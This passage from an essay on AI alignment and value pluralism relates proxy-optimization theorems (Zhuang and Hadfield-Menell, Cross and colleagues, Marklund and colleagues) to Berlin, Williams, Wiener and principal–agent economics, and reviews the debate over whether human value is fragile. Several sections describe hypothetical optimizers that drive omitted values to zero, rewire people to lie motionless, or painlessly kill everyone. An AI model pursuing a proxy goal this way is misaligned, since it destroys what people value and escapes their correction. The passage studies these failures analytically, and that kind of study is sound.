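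Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this outcome may not be bad, as when the amounts in the twelve-unit example simply add. Their second theorem gives a condition under which it is bad, namely that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact set. Roughly, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than that level. This condition holds if and only if full optimization of each incomplete proxy takes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough.

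The proviso matters a great deal. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026), a philosophical reply to the paper, gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, whose sum is true value. Resources allow at most about 3.32 of each, or 4.25 of one and none of the other. A machine that maximizes happiness alone ends up with a total of 4.25, which is a loss if the world started with 3 of each but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases, and the damage is limited because beauty can't fall below zero. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a worst possible level. It therefore excludes the twelve-unit example, where value can't go below zero and the machine still destroys all of it.

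Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own illustration has a similar limit. A recommender system affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. As the system optimizes for these, true utility rises, levels off and then falls. The best arrangement sets each attribute at 5, for a total of 20. Maximizing only the two rewarded attributes sets them at about 7.07 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss stops at 29 per cent because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity or well-being below zero would also use up resources.

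One referee for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that published the paper, restated the theorems in plain prose to show how much of their content was already in the assumptions. Put that way, the second theorem is close to a tautology: pushing the world arbitrarily far makes it arbitrarily bad unless there is a way of pushing it that doesn't.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum now and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they started. Anyone making the argument has to show what the machine will do (the theorem) and that people have reason to mind (Actual Balance). Pluralists had good arguments for the second point long before anyone wrote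 about AI alignment, but the work on optimization added something they lacked on the first.

The first theorem also makes a questionable assumption, that cutting an omitted attribute always frees resources for the included ones. Some goods seem to depend on others. If people could be happy only when they were free, a machine that maximized happiness would gain nothing by taking away their freedom. The same referee complained that the paper left the role of such assumptions largely unexplained. The natural reply is that a more powerful machine has more ways to separate goods that usually go together, but the theorem doesn't prove this claim about technology.

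The theorems also assume that nobody changes the goal or restricts how the robot pursues it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no harm if it holds every omitted attribute at its starting level. From a split of (1, 3, 8), for example, it could still move to (2, 2, 8), raising true value from 2.88 to 3.17, but no further. Another NeurIPS referee objected that holding things constant can be harmful, since a robot that had to keep a growing tree at the same height would have to keep cutting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a human can reach the best state by repeatedly giving the robot a new goal, made up of the attributes that currently matter most and least at the margin. But to choose those attributes, the human would have to know how much each contributes to true utility, and a designer who knew that could have put it in the original goal.

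### Moral theories and the Golem Genie

Muehlhauser and Helm had earlier applied the same idea to whole moral theories. They imagine a Golem Genie, named after the creature of Jewish folklore that follows orders to the letter and might polish a dish until it is as thin as paper. The genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. It has superpower, which lets it reach its goals by efficient methods that nobody expected, and literalness, meaning it follows exact specifications and has no common sense to fill the gaps. They think a superintelligent AI would resemble the genie, and call such an AI a "machine superoptimizer" so that readers won't expect it to be wise or modest.

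They start with hedonistic utilitarianism, where the machine's behavior depends on how someone has specified pleasure. If the specification refers to the activity that certain brain regions add to human sensations, the machine might alter people so that lying motionless on the ground feels as good as anything can. If it refers to reward signals in general, the machine might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal set to the highest possible number. A machine that only minimized human suffering would painlessly kill everyone.

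Satisfying people's desires is no better as a goal. A machine could build a utopia that met everyone's present wishes, but it would be easier to rewire people so that all they wanted was to lie quietly. Muehlhauser and Helm add that desires conflict, both between people and within a single person, so no world could satisfy them all as they stand. Rewiring people would remove these conflicts. Berlin had argued that people could permanently end the conflicts between their values only by replacing those values with different ones, which he took as a reason to give up on perfect harmony. A machine told to maximize satisfaction would instead change what people want in order to end the conflicts.

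They argue that rules don't solve the problem either. If the rules are not among the machine's goals, the machine will look for ways around them. If they are, someone has to specify what "harm" and "human" mean, which raises the same difficulties as specifying "pleasure".

Because people dislike these worlds, Muehlhauser and Helm conclude that people value things besides pleasure. They present the cases as aids to intuition and admit they can't show that every moral theory would fail. They don't test rule utilitarianism, virtue ethics or Ross's duties, for instance, but invite readers to do so.

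Their cases mix two kinds of failure. A committed hedonist might welcome a universe of tiny, blissful minds, so that case tests whether pleasure is all that matters. But a hedonist has no reason to welcome a program that raises a number and feels nothing. That outcome shows only that somebody defined pleasure badly, and a correct pluralist theory could fail in the same way. The distinction matters more for moral philosophy than for someone about to switch on an AI, because either failure would ruin the result.

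Literalness is also the more doubtful of the genie's properties, since today's language models read instructions with a good deal of common sense. But the omission theorem doesn't depend on literalness, since a machine can understand what people value without pursuing it.

### Freedom, happiness and the experience machine

Yudkowsky's point in the Arbital entry, that a happiness maximizer would promote freedom only until it found better means, also gives a test of whether one value reduces to another. Suppose that a unit of resource produces 2 units of happiness if spent on freedom and 1 if spent on entertainment. A machine that cares only about happiness will then promote freedom, and nobody could tell from its behaviour that it didn't value freedom for its own sake. If it later learns to stimulate brains directly and gets 50 units of happiness for the same resource, it will stop spending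 anything on freedom, even though its goal hasn't changed.

We can test whether freedom is only a means to happiness by imagining that something maximizes happiness using any possible method, then asking whether freedom would survive and whether we would mind if it didn't. If we would mind, freedom is more than a means. Everyday life is a poor guide because people have few options, and most things that make them happier also bring other goods.

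*An Even Deeper Atheism* (Joe Carlsmith, 2024) quotes a comparison by the blogger Scott Alexander that extends this to entire moral theories. The theories are like train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track for several stops, then go to opposite sides of the map. They mostly agree on familiar questions, such as whether to steal from the poor, but diverge when taken to extremes. Utilitarianism then recommends filling the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality recommends singing songs of praise forever in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

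In 1974, the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether you would plug into an "experience machine" that gave you any experiences you wanted, if you would then believe they were real. Many people say they would not, which suggests that they want more from life than experiences. Nozick and Yudkowsky both keep one good at its maximum, take away others that usually accompany it, and ask whether anything is missing. As an argument against hedonism, Nozick's came first and reaches the same conclusion.

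Nozick, though, assumes that his device exists and that a person can decline to use it. Yudkowsky explains why something like it might get built and used on people who never asked for it, because simulating a good life could take a happiness maximizer far fewer resources than providing one. Nozick's device would probably also be wasteful by the maximizer's measure, since it gives people varied and interesting experiences when one very pleasant experience on a loop would score at least as well. And the optimizer test can be applied to any single proposed value, including complexity, knowledge or the satisfaction of desire.

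A hedonist can reply to both arguments that people learned to want freedom and real friendship in a world where these reliably made them happy, and so still want them in imaginary cases where they no longer bring happiness. The optimizer makes the cases more extreme, which may make people's reactions to them less reliable. Those reactions also vary. Carlsmith reports that a decent number of people, including several friends, endorse values that experience machines or endless repetition would satisfy. Pluralists therefore can't treat the test as proof of their view. It does rebut one lazy argument for monism, that because two goods rise together, one must be a means to the other.

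### What pluralism gains

Adding the optimizer produces a prediction that could turn out to be false, whereas pluralism alone doesn't predict what anyone will do. The prediction is that if a powerful machine pursues a fixed goal that omits something people value, and the omitted thing uses resources the machine can redirect, the machine will reduce it as far as it can. This is a prediction about the long run, and Neth observes that the theorem doesn't specify how fast it happens, though experiments on trained systems have found a similar rise and fall in true value.

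The work also measures what people lose. Berlin insisted that when someone gives up liberty for equality, the loss of liberty remains, but he didn't say how large it was. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the best feasible value minus the value that maximizing the proxy produces. Actual proxy loss starts from the current value instead. In the twelve-unit example, starting from (2, 2, 8), the ideal loss is 4 and the actual loss is 3.17 if the goods multiply. If value is the sum of their square roots, the losses are 1.10 and 0.76.

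These figures require a numerical scale, which Williams would have refused to supply. One NeurIPS referee of the original paper similarly doubted that a single number could capture human preferences over broad and general tasks. But much of the argument works without such a scale. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, and Neth notes that the ranking may be incomplete.

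Suppose that in the twelve-unit example health, knowledge and friendship still multiply, but each is first raised to a positive power that represents its weight, and there is no fact about which weights are correct. The best split then depends on the weights, but under all of them (6, 6, 0) has a value of zero and any split with some of each good has a positive value. A pluralist who thinks there is no exchange rate between the goods can therefore still say that the machine has made things worse, though not by how much.

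Third, the link gives a reason to think that a nearly right goal may not be good enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) says that the best option according to an "almost" right proxy could be disastrous by the standard of the true objective. In ordinary life, small errors about value usually have small effects because people consider only a few options, most of them tolerable. An optimizer searches for the option that scores highest on the proxy, and that option's score may be the one that is wrong.

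Cross and colleagues make this precise. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. The agent agrees with its designers about three of them but gives its highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. With a million settings, a single such mistake would do just as much harm, even though the agent would agree with its designers 99.9999 per cent of the time. They also prove that if the possible states of the world form a continuous range, then for any standard of agreement short of perfection, some goal meets the standard and still leads to the worst outcome. They construct such a goal by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point.

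They also extend Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model to goals that include every attribute but trade them off wrongly. They show that for every state where raising any attribute means lowering another, some such goal makes the agent choose that state. A restaurant agent whose goal includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might still sacrifice satisfaction entirely. In the twelve-unit example, a machine that adds the three amounts, with a weight of 1.01 on health and 1 on the others, will put all 12 units into health. If the goods multiply, the true value is then zero. A machine that multiplies the amounts but gives friendship too small an exponent might choose (5, 5, 2) and keep 92 per cent of the value. Both machines have a complete list of values, but the second does better because its goal has roughly the right form.

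These results are weaker in one respect than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omission theorem, which covers every goal that omits an attribute. Cross and colleagues show that some bad goals pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. They say that the goal with the spike isn't particularly natural, and that they would need a probability distribution over goals to estimate the risk. Their results therefore show that a nearly right goal may not be good enough, but how often this happens is an empirical question.

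Adding a value that doesn't belong can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay in an ordinary state with no reward or move to an intermediate state, which is slightly bad in itself but gives access to a very valuable one. If the designer attaches even a small reward to the intermediate state because it is useful, the agent may stay there permanently, which is worse than never leaving the ordinary state. A designer who listed every plausible good to be safe, including money, could make this mistake. The question that divides pluralists from monists, whether a good is basic or only a means, is therefore a practical one for whoever specifies the goal.

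*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) draws the closest connection between optimization and description length. It gives a lower bound on how many bits of information about human preferences a designer must supply before a very capable agent can safely maximize a fixed goal. The bound is D divided by p. D measures how far the required performance exceeds what the agent would achieve by maximizing an arbitrary goal, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p is the best chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound includes p because any one safe outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many.

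Suppose that an arbitrary goal would score about 0.000001 and that safety requires 0.9. D is then about 17.5 bits. If the agent has at most one chance in a thousand of reaching any given outcome, the designer must supply at least 17,500 bits, or about two kilobytes. At one chance in a billion, the minimum is about two gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues think the real figure would be far larger, and suggest millions or billions of terabytes for an agent that maintains a company's software.

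The bound depends on the strong assumption that an agent who learns how good one outcome is learns nothing about how good any other is. This treats value as the giant table of separate judgments that Yudkowsky described in the story of the burning building, so the theorem assumes incompressibility and can't be evidence for it. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting similar outcomes share the same value, and argue that the number of bits would probably still be very large. But they still assume that the value of each group of outcomes is independent of the others, which anyone who thinks a few principles explain most of what people value will also reject.

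Their result about weaker agents does not require independence. It assumes that some of the policies that look equally good in advance would turn out better than others. Given that, for any limit on the number of bits, however low, there is a goal within the limit and a level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than it could with no information. The machine in the twelve-unit example was in this position as it moved from (2, 2, 8) to (4, 4, 4), when pursuing a goal that left out friendship was still making the community better off.

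## Had anyone made that link before?

Yudkowsky's argument combines four ideas that can be held separately: people value many things, a stated goal leaves some of them out, pursuing the goal hard destroys whatever it leaves out, and no short statement of the goal would be complete. Among the pluralists, Berlin is the obvious candidate for having combined them earlier, because he also thought that people who pursue an ideal with enough power do terrible damage.

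### Berlin on the price of harmony

Berlin's argument starts from three assumptions he found in Western thinkers from Plato onwards: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find it, and all the true answers fit together. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, which The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, he compares the combined answers to a completed jigsaw puzzle. Applied to ethics, the assumptions imply that a perfect life for everyone exists in principle, even if only God knows what it is.

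If people could be just, happy and creative forever, the gain would seem to outweigh any one-time sacrifice needed to get there. Berlin thought that Lenin, Trotsky and Mao reasoned this way. Someone who knows the only path also has no reason to let others choose a different one. If you object that a policy would make you less free, the leader replies that you are mistaken about what you need. Berlin's *A Message to the 21st Century*, a 1994 address for a degree ceremony in Toronto, describes how this escalates. The leader first tries to persuade those who resist, then passes laws against them, then coerces them, and finally turns to terror, justifying each stage by the same calculation.

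*Two Concepts of Liberty* connects the argument to freedom. The Open University's course on the lecture, *Two concepts of freedom*, separates a historical claim, that belief in a "final solution" has led to atrocities, from a claim of principle, that human goals cannot all be reconciled. Choice links the two claims. If people's ends never conflicted, nobody would face an agonizing choice, so the freedom to choose would lose its central importance, and a ruler could take it away to reach the perfect state sooner. But if ends do conflict, people have good reason to value that freedom, and a ruler who takes it away can never reach the perfect state.

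Berlin has another argument, which a monist could accept in full because it doesn't depend on conflicts between values. He argues that the sacrifices people make for an ideal are certain, while the ideal is not. He takes this from Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical who called an infinitely remote end a trap. Berlin adds that every solution to a social problem creates new problems that nobody foresaw.

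However, uncertainty may not stop a believer. Suppose a revolutionary thinks a plan that will kill 100,000 people has a one in a thousand chance of securing good lives for a billion. If the revolutionary simply counts lives, the expected gain is a million good lives, so the plan still looks worthwhile. This gives Berlin a reason to want the stronger conclusion that the goal is incoherent, not merely unlikely.

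### Does monism lead to tyranny?

In *Berlin on the Compatibility of Values, Ideals, and "Ends"*, an early critic, MacCallum (1967), called Berlin's target the "compatibility conviction". MacCallum distinguished the charge that this conviction is false from the charge that it does harm, and listed three harms Berlin attributed to it: leading people to undervalue freedom of choice, supporting ruthless tyranny, and hiding how many different values there are.

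The distinction matters because a false belief can be harmless. The conviction that all values are compatible doesn't by itself lead anyone to act. A tyrant must also believe that the harmony is achievable, that he knows how to achieve it, that force will work, and that using force won't spoil the harmony. A monk who thinks that values are reconciled only in heaven may share the conviction but have no plan to impose.

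Berlin's diagnosis was more complex than his best known passages suggest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, *Two Concepts of Liberty* attacks both monism and the idea that a person's true self is something other than the individual, such as a nation or pure reason. Together, these ideas let a ruler describe coercion as liberation, since the victims' "real" selves supposedly want what the ruler wants.

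Barlow (2013), in *Value Monism and its Consequences*, argues that even this combination is too broad a target. He distinguishes theories with a single measure, such as utility, from what he calls coherence perfectionism, which holds that there are many values but that they fit together when correctly understood. On this view, a value that does not fit either is not genuine or needs to be reinterpreted. A coherence perfectionist could include among these values a duty to treat others as free and equal persons, which would rule out tyranny even if the perfectionist were certain that those who disagreed were wrong. Barlow concludes that the content of people's moral aims matters more than whether their theory of value is monist.

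Berlin could reply that if a theory permits reinterpretation, its followers can reinterpret the duty of respect too. If respecting people means giving them what their rational selves would want, coercion might count as respect. Barlow's safeguard works only if "respect" keeps its ordinary meaning even when that meaning is inconvenient. Berlin's reply would be a fair warning about redefining values, but it is narrower than the claim that monism leads to bloodshed.

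The historical evidence doesn't establish the broad claim either. Berlin names tyrants who believed in a final harmony, but he doesn't count the monists who harmed nobody, such as Sidgwick. A tyrant also doesn't have to be a monist, because a ruler could agree that the victims are losing something of real value and still think the loss is justified.

Berlin comes closer to the omission theorem in the Toronto address than in his argument about harmony. He asks there how to restrain the champions of one value or another, "each of whom tends to trample upon the rest". A champion of equality can destroy liberty without hating it. But Berlin attributes the trampling to fanaticism and doesn't explain why someone without strong feelings would do the same. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot has no feelings, and it drives the omitted attributes down because doing so frees resources.

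### Williams and the utilitarian agent

Williams criticized the pursuit of a single standard more directly than Berlin did, in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. The essay is famous for two stories. George is offered work on weapons of mass destruction, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do more harm. Jim can save nineteen of twenty captives by shooting one of them. Utilitarianism implies that George should accept and Jim should shoot. Williams thinks this is wrong in George's case and probably right in Jim's, so the stories are not simply two counterexamples.

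Williams objects to how utilitarians reach the answer. They treat the commitments someone has built a life around as one set of satisfactions among many, and require the person to drop them whenever other people's projects change the total. The agent becomes a channel that takes in everybody's projects and puts out the best available decision. Williams calls this an attack on the agent's integrity, in the literal sense of wholeness.

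Adding integrity to the list of things utilitarianism counts would not satisfy Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), indirect utilitarians such as Peter Railton and Amartya Sen have tried this, but it misses his point. He thought that anyone prepared to weigh a deep commitment in units of utility had already given up the argument.

The objection is also hard to apply to machines, because an AI that only turned everyone's projects into the best available outcome would have no life of its own to be alienated from. Many people would want a machine to do something quite close to what Williams found absurd to demand of a person.

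Other parts of the essay are closer to Yudkowsky. Smart had discussed a man who gets pleasure from an electrode in his brain, and had suggested that we call a satisfaction "happiness" only if we approve of it. Williams asks where a utilitarian could get this extra approval, since satisfaction is the only source of value in utilitarianism. Yudkowsky's imaginary programmers have the same problem when the AI proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre. They want to say that this happiness isn't worthwhile, but that judgment depends on values they haven't given the machine.

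Williams also observes that people's happiness depends on qualities, such as spontaneity, that fit poorly with constant calculation. A utilitarian who refused to count preferences for such qualities would be remodelling the world towards kinds of happiness that suited the theory, rather than serving people's happiness. He says that utilitarianism's light burden in government shows "how little of the world's moral luggage it is prepared to pick up". His example of what it leaves out is equity. Ignoring who gets what makes decisions easier, but that does not justify ignoring it.

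One of Williams's arguments describes a danger of maximizing that can arise even when the goal omits no values. Suppose a utilitarian always takes the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can raise the stakes, and the utilitarian then has to go further to prevent the new worst outcome. Each step is justified when the utilitarian takes it, but the series ends in disaster. He thinks people can limit such conflicts only if they are firmly disposed to do less than the calculation requires.

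Williams therefore had the idea that a single standard can leave out much of what matters, and he saw that maximizing it could go badly. But his utilitarians are people and governments with ordinary powers. He doesn't ask what would happen as the maximizer grew more powerful, and he gives no reason to think that a good standard would be too long to write down.

### Wiener's machine

The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, supplied the idea of a powerful maximizer more than a decade before Williams's essay. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the idea that a machine can never surpass its makers; Arthur Samuel's draughts program had already learned to beat Samuel. Wiener worried mainly that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, in which case they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is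 the purpose which we really desire".

His example is a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games, in which it tries to win as many points as it can. If the points don't match what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything else the country cares about, including its survival. This is a clear case of omission, because the score leaves out national survival.

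Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), where he compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death at work. Yudkowsky's story of the burning building is of the same type, and a family member dies in it too.

So Wiener described the optimizer, the loss of whatever its goal omitted, and the difficulty of stopping it in time, but he did not explain why the right purpose should be so hard to state. A reader of the 1960 article could reasonably conclude that engineers need to check the goal carefully before they switch the machine on. Yudkowsky argues that they could check everything they had thought of and still leave out something essential, because what people want consists of so many independent facts.

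### Rewards, measures and neglected work

Management theorists and economists studied the same mechanism in human workers rather than machines. Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collects cases in which organizations reward one thing and want another. Universities hope for good teaching but reward research. Orphanages are supposed to place children in good homes, but if their budgets depend on how many children they house, their directors have a reason to keep the children. American soldiers in the Second World War went home when they had won the war, whereas in Vietnam they went home when their tour of duty ended, regardless of how the war was going. Kerr blames this partly on a fascination with "objective" criteria, which leads managers to reward what they can easily see and count.

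In the same year Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in a discussion of the difficulty of controlling the British money supply that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better known wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's version is about prediction. It implies that the central bank loses a useful relationship between two statistics, but not that anything people value is destroyed.

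Donald Campbell, the psychologist who proposed vicarious selectors, made that further claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a programme in Texarkana, schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to the test questions, so the pupils lost learning time and their scores stopped measuring what they had learned.

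Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom turned observations like these into a theory in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides time between tasks, and the employer can measure performance in only some of them. Teachers are a typical case, since test scores measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. The worker's private cost depends on the hours spent on each task, and the employer chooses a basic wage and a bonus rate for whatever is measurable.

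With one measurable task, one unmeasurable task and a worker who does not mind risk, the best bonus rate is

B₁ − B₂ × D

where B₁ is the value to the employer of another hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of another hour on the unmeasured task, and D is the time that each extra measured hour takes away from unmeasured work. Suppose that an hour of measured work is worth £30, an hour of unmeasured work is worth £40, and each extra hour on the first takes half an hour from the second. The best bonus is then £10 an hour, not £30. If the unmeasured work were worth £80 an hour, the best bonus would be minus £10, which means that the employer should discourage the very thing it can measure. When the worker does mind risk, an unreliable measure pushes the bonus closer to zero.

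In the extreme case, the worker finds an hour equally tiring whichever task it goes to. Suppose the worker would happily work eight hours for a fixed wage, and the value of the job is the hours on one task multiplied by the hours on the other. The worker doesn't care how the time is divided and will spend four hours on each task if asked, for a value of 16. Now suppose only one task can be measured, and the employer adds a bonus of even a penny for work on it. An hour on that task then pays more and is no more tiring, so the worker spends all eight hours on it and the value of the job falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best contract contains no bonus.

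The omission theorem has the same logic, with a machine in place of the worker. At least some of the later researchers knew this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compared the goals of AI systems to incomplete contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), two years before the theorem appeared at NeurIPS.

There are two important differences. Holmström and Milgrom's employer knows about both tasks and what each is worth, but cannot measure one of them, whereas Yudkowsky's programmers may not know what they have forgotten. The employer can also easily weaken the incentive and rely on the worker's willingness to do a decent job, which works because the worker was prepared to do some of each task anyway. A machine with no goal except its score has no such willingness.

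### Writing down several objectives

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) approaches the problem through specification. It is a manual for making decisions when several things matter. In their study of where to build an airport for Mexico City, the objectives were cost, capacity, travel time, safety, noise and the number of people displaced. The analyst asks the decision-makers how much of one objective they would give up to gain more of another, and builds a single utility function from their answers.

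Keeney and Raiffa worked out when such a function adds the objectives together and when it multiplies them, which determines how much is lost by leaving one out. One test compares two gambles in which health and knowledge can each turn out well or badly. In the first, there is an even chance that both turn out well or both badly. In the second, exactly one turns out well, and each is equally likely to be that one. Each good has a 50 per cent chance of turning out well in both gambles, so someone who adds the values of the two goods will be indifferent between the gambles. Someone who multiplies them will prefer the first, because one of the goods always turns out badly in the second.

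They also say that a list of objectives should be complete, and discuss testing each item by asking whether leaving it out could change which option is best. They warn that several items might each fail this test and still matter together. The test is sensible for choosing between a few airport sites, but its result depends on the options being compared. Nobody comparing two sites would list "the passengers should remain conscious" as an objective, since both sites satisfy it, but a machine that searched a much larger set of plans might find one that violates it.

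This shows how close Keeney and Raiffa came to making the link. They considered many values, set an explicit goal, and worried about leaving things out, but a human committee supplied the options and could reject a recommendation that looked mad. They also thought a competent analyst could be complete enough for the decision at hand, which seems right for an airport.

### Denied conflicts and missing values

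Berlin's planner and Yudkowsky's machine fail for different reasons. The planner's mistake is to deny that values conflict, and a planner could make it even with a complete and accurate list of everything people value. If the planner believed that one arrangement of society would provide all of it in full, Berlin would still expect them to sacrifice a generation for an arrangement that cannot exist. Better definitions of justice and mercy wouldn't help, because the two would still call for different sentences for the same crime.

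A machine could represent every conflict among its goals correctly and trade health against knowledge at a reasonable rate, but have goals that omit friendship. It would not assume a final harmony, yet it would still use up whatever friendship needs. Berlin's remedy of accepting that ends conflict and looking for a compromise does not protect a good that the compromise leaves out. Adding friendship to the machine's goals, in the right relation to everything else, would solve the problem.

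The contrast is less clear in real cases, since a tyrant can both deny that values conflict and care about only one of them. The phrase "the right relation to everything else" also assumes that such a relation exists, which Berlin and Williams doubted for some conflicts. Still, if the machine's goal were complete and correct, the harm that concerns Yudkowsky would disappear. If everyone gave up the belief in final harmony, Berlin would expect fewer atrocities, but people would still lose liberty for the sake of equality and mercy for the sake of justice. He even thought that if a society agreed on all its goals and had only technical problems left, its people's moral imagination would have died.

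Most of the alignment argument was therefore available by 1991, though not from the pluralists. Wiener had described a machine that sacrifices whatever its score leaves out, and Holmström and Milgrom had proved that even a small reward for one task can destroy the value of a job that also depends on another. Combining the two gives most of the omission theorem.

None of these writers claimed that the list of what people value is too long to write down, or that a powerful optimizer might produce something worthless from a nearly complete list. Combining those claims with the older mechanism seems to have been new. But the mechanism is the best-supported part, since economists had a proof of it and plenty of cases. The claims Yudkowsky added, about length and fragility, rest mainly on thought experiments and an argument from evolution.

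## Is human value as fragile as the thesis says?

Yudkowsky argued for the fragility of value by imagining minds that each lack a single human value, such as boredom. A theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell supports it for goals that leave something out entirely. Neither shows that real machines would make errors of this kind, which is what most of the debate has been about.

### Faces and neighbours

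In 2019 Katja Grace, an AI forecaster, raised two doubts. First, people's values already differ slightly from one another, and this does not seem to be a disaster. Second, machine learning copies complicated things without leaving out essential parts. Someone writing down what a human face looks like might forget to mention nostrils, but a network trained on photographs generates faces with nostrils. Leaving consciousness or boredom out of an account of human values looks like the same kind of mistake as forgetting nostrils, and a system that learned values from examples might not make it. Carlsmith cites Grace's related point that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways of being "slightly different".

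The comparison is flawed because a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an optimizer looks for whatever scores highest. Suppose a program searches all possible pictures for the one that a network rates as most face-like. The winner may be a pattern that nobody would recognize as a face, because nothing like it was in the network's training data. Grace's argument is therefore more reassuring about systems that imitate than about systems that search. Marklund and colleagues draw a similar line in their work on how much information a safe goal requires. Their results cover objectives that score outcomes but not those that score actions directly, such as copying what people do. But a designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can still reward an AI for curing it, and can't get a cure from an AI that only copies people.

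John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied to Grace that nobody has said what "slightly" means. Two descriptions that seem similar to a human may be far apart in the terms a machine uses, and vice versa. For example, boredom is a single word in English, but it might take up a large part of a program.

Grace also pointed out that a flawed AI might not take over abruptly. If people can keep modifying it and building new systems, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows.

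### What is altered, and what happens next

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, reviewed Grace's essay and thought both sides were debating an incomplete question. He argued that fragility is how sensitive the value of an outcome is to a particular change in the starting conditions, given the process that follows. Altering a maximizer's utility function is different from altering the training of a system that learns from people, and the same alteration can do more or less harm depending on the process.

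For example, suppose that an AI can choose among a million plans, and its faulty goal gives the highest scores to ten disasters. A maximizer will choose one of the ten. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-scoring few per cent. If it picks from the top 1 per cent, or 10,000 plans, its chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Both designs have the same faulty goal, so two people who agree about everything else will disagree about whether value is fragile if one expects maximizers and the other expects quantilizers.

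Turner also observed that Yudkowsky's original sentence isn't specifically about AI. Yudkowsky claims that a future will be almost worthless unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals. If nothing steers the future towards human morals, it follows that nobody will have optimized it for them. To conclude that it will contain almost nothing of worth, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that a decent world uses resources that would serve most other goals better if used differently. The omission theorem assumes something close to this.

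Wentworth preferred to leave the process out, so that people could work out once which errors are harmful and then apply the answer to many scenarios. The two eventually agreed that the more exact question is under which errors the outcome that scores highest on the faulty goal is still nearly the best by the true goal.

A goal that is only slightly wrong about every outcome is safe, however powerful the AI is. Suppose the true goal scores outcomes out of 100, and the faulty goal is never off by more than 2 points. If the best possible outcome is worth 90, the faulty goal gives it at least 88. The AI picks the outcome with the highest faulty score, so its choice must also score at least 88 on the faulty goal and be truly worth at least 86. The loss can't exceed 4 points. To do serious damage, a goal has to be badly wrong about something, as Cross and colleagues' railway agent was about one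 setting of its switches. A commenter on a later essay by Carlsmith described this as a problem of generalization, not approximation. The goal fits well where people checked it and fails to fit somewhere else.

### Mixed goals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used similar arithmetic in *On the fragility of values*. He imagined a utility function with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and set the value of a world equal to the score of its lowest component. If the programmers forget autonomy, the AI never raises it above zero, so the world's value is zero.

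But suppose they include all hundred, and the AI also has an unrelated goal whose score always lies between 0 and 1. An AI that maximizes the sum of the two scores will never sacrifice more than one unit of human value, because the other goal can add at most one unit to the total. If the best possible world is worth 1,000, people lose at most a thousandth of it. Armstrong concluded that values are fragile while someone is defining them, but reasonably robust once they are fully coded.

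This shows that an AI can produce a good world without sharing human values exactly. Its goal can include other things, as long as the human part is complete and the rest is bounded. Wei Dai's alien didn't meet the second condition because its desire for pleasurable matter grew with every star and crowded out everything else.

Some readers objected to the first half of the argument. One pointed out that things can exist in large quantities without anyone trying to maximize them, as carbon dioxide does. Armstrong answered that this is true of very few things, since industry mass-produces only a few of all the possible molecules. Another reader objected to measuring value by its lowest component. With a thousand components, an AI following that rule might refuse to multiply 999 of them a thousandfold if this lowered the last by 0.001 per cent. This is a good objection because the rule itself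 makes value fragile. If the components were added together instead, forgetting autonomy would reduce value far less.

A further comment addressed the LessWrong Wiki's telephone number example, in which nine correct digits out of ten are worth nothing. Someone who tries to memorize a twelve-digit number and then write it down will probably get it wrong, but someone who writes each digit as they hear it and can ask for corrections will probably get it right. The commenter inferred that the fragility lies in how people put values into a machine, not in the values themselves. Training children includes error correction, and it gives most of them good enough ethics.

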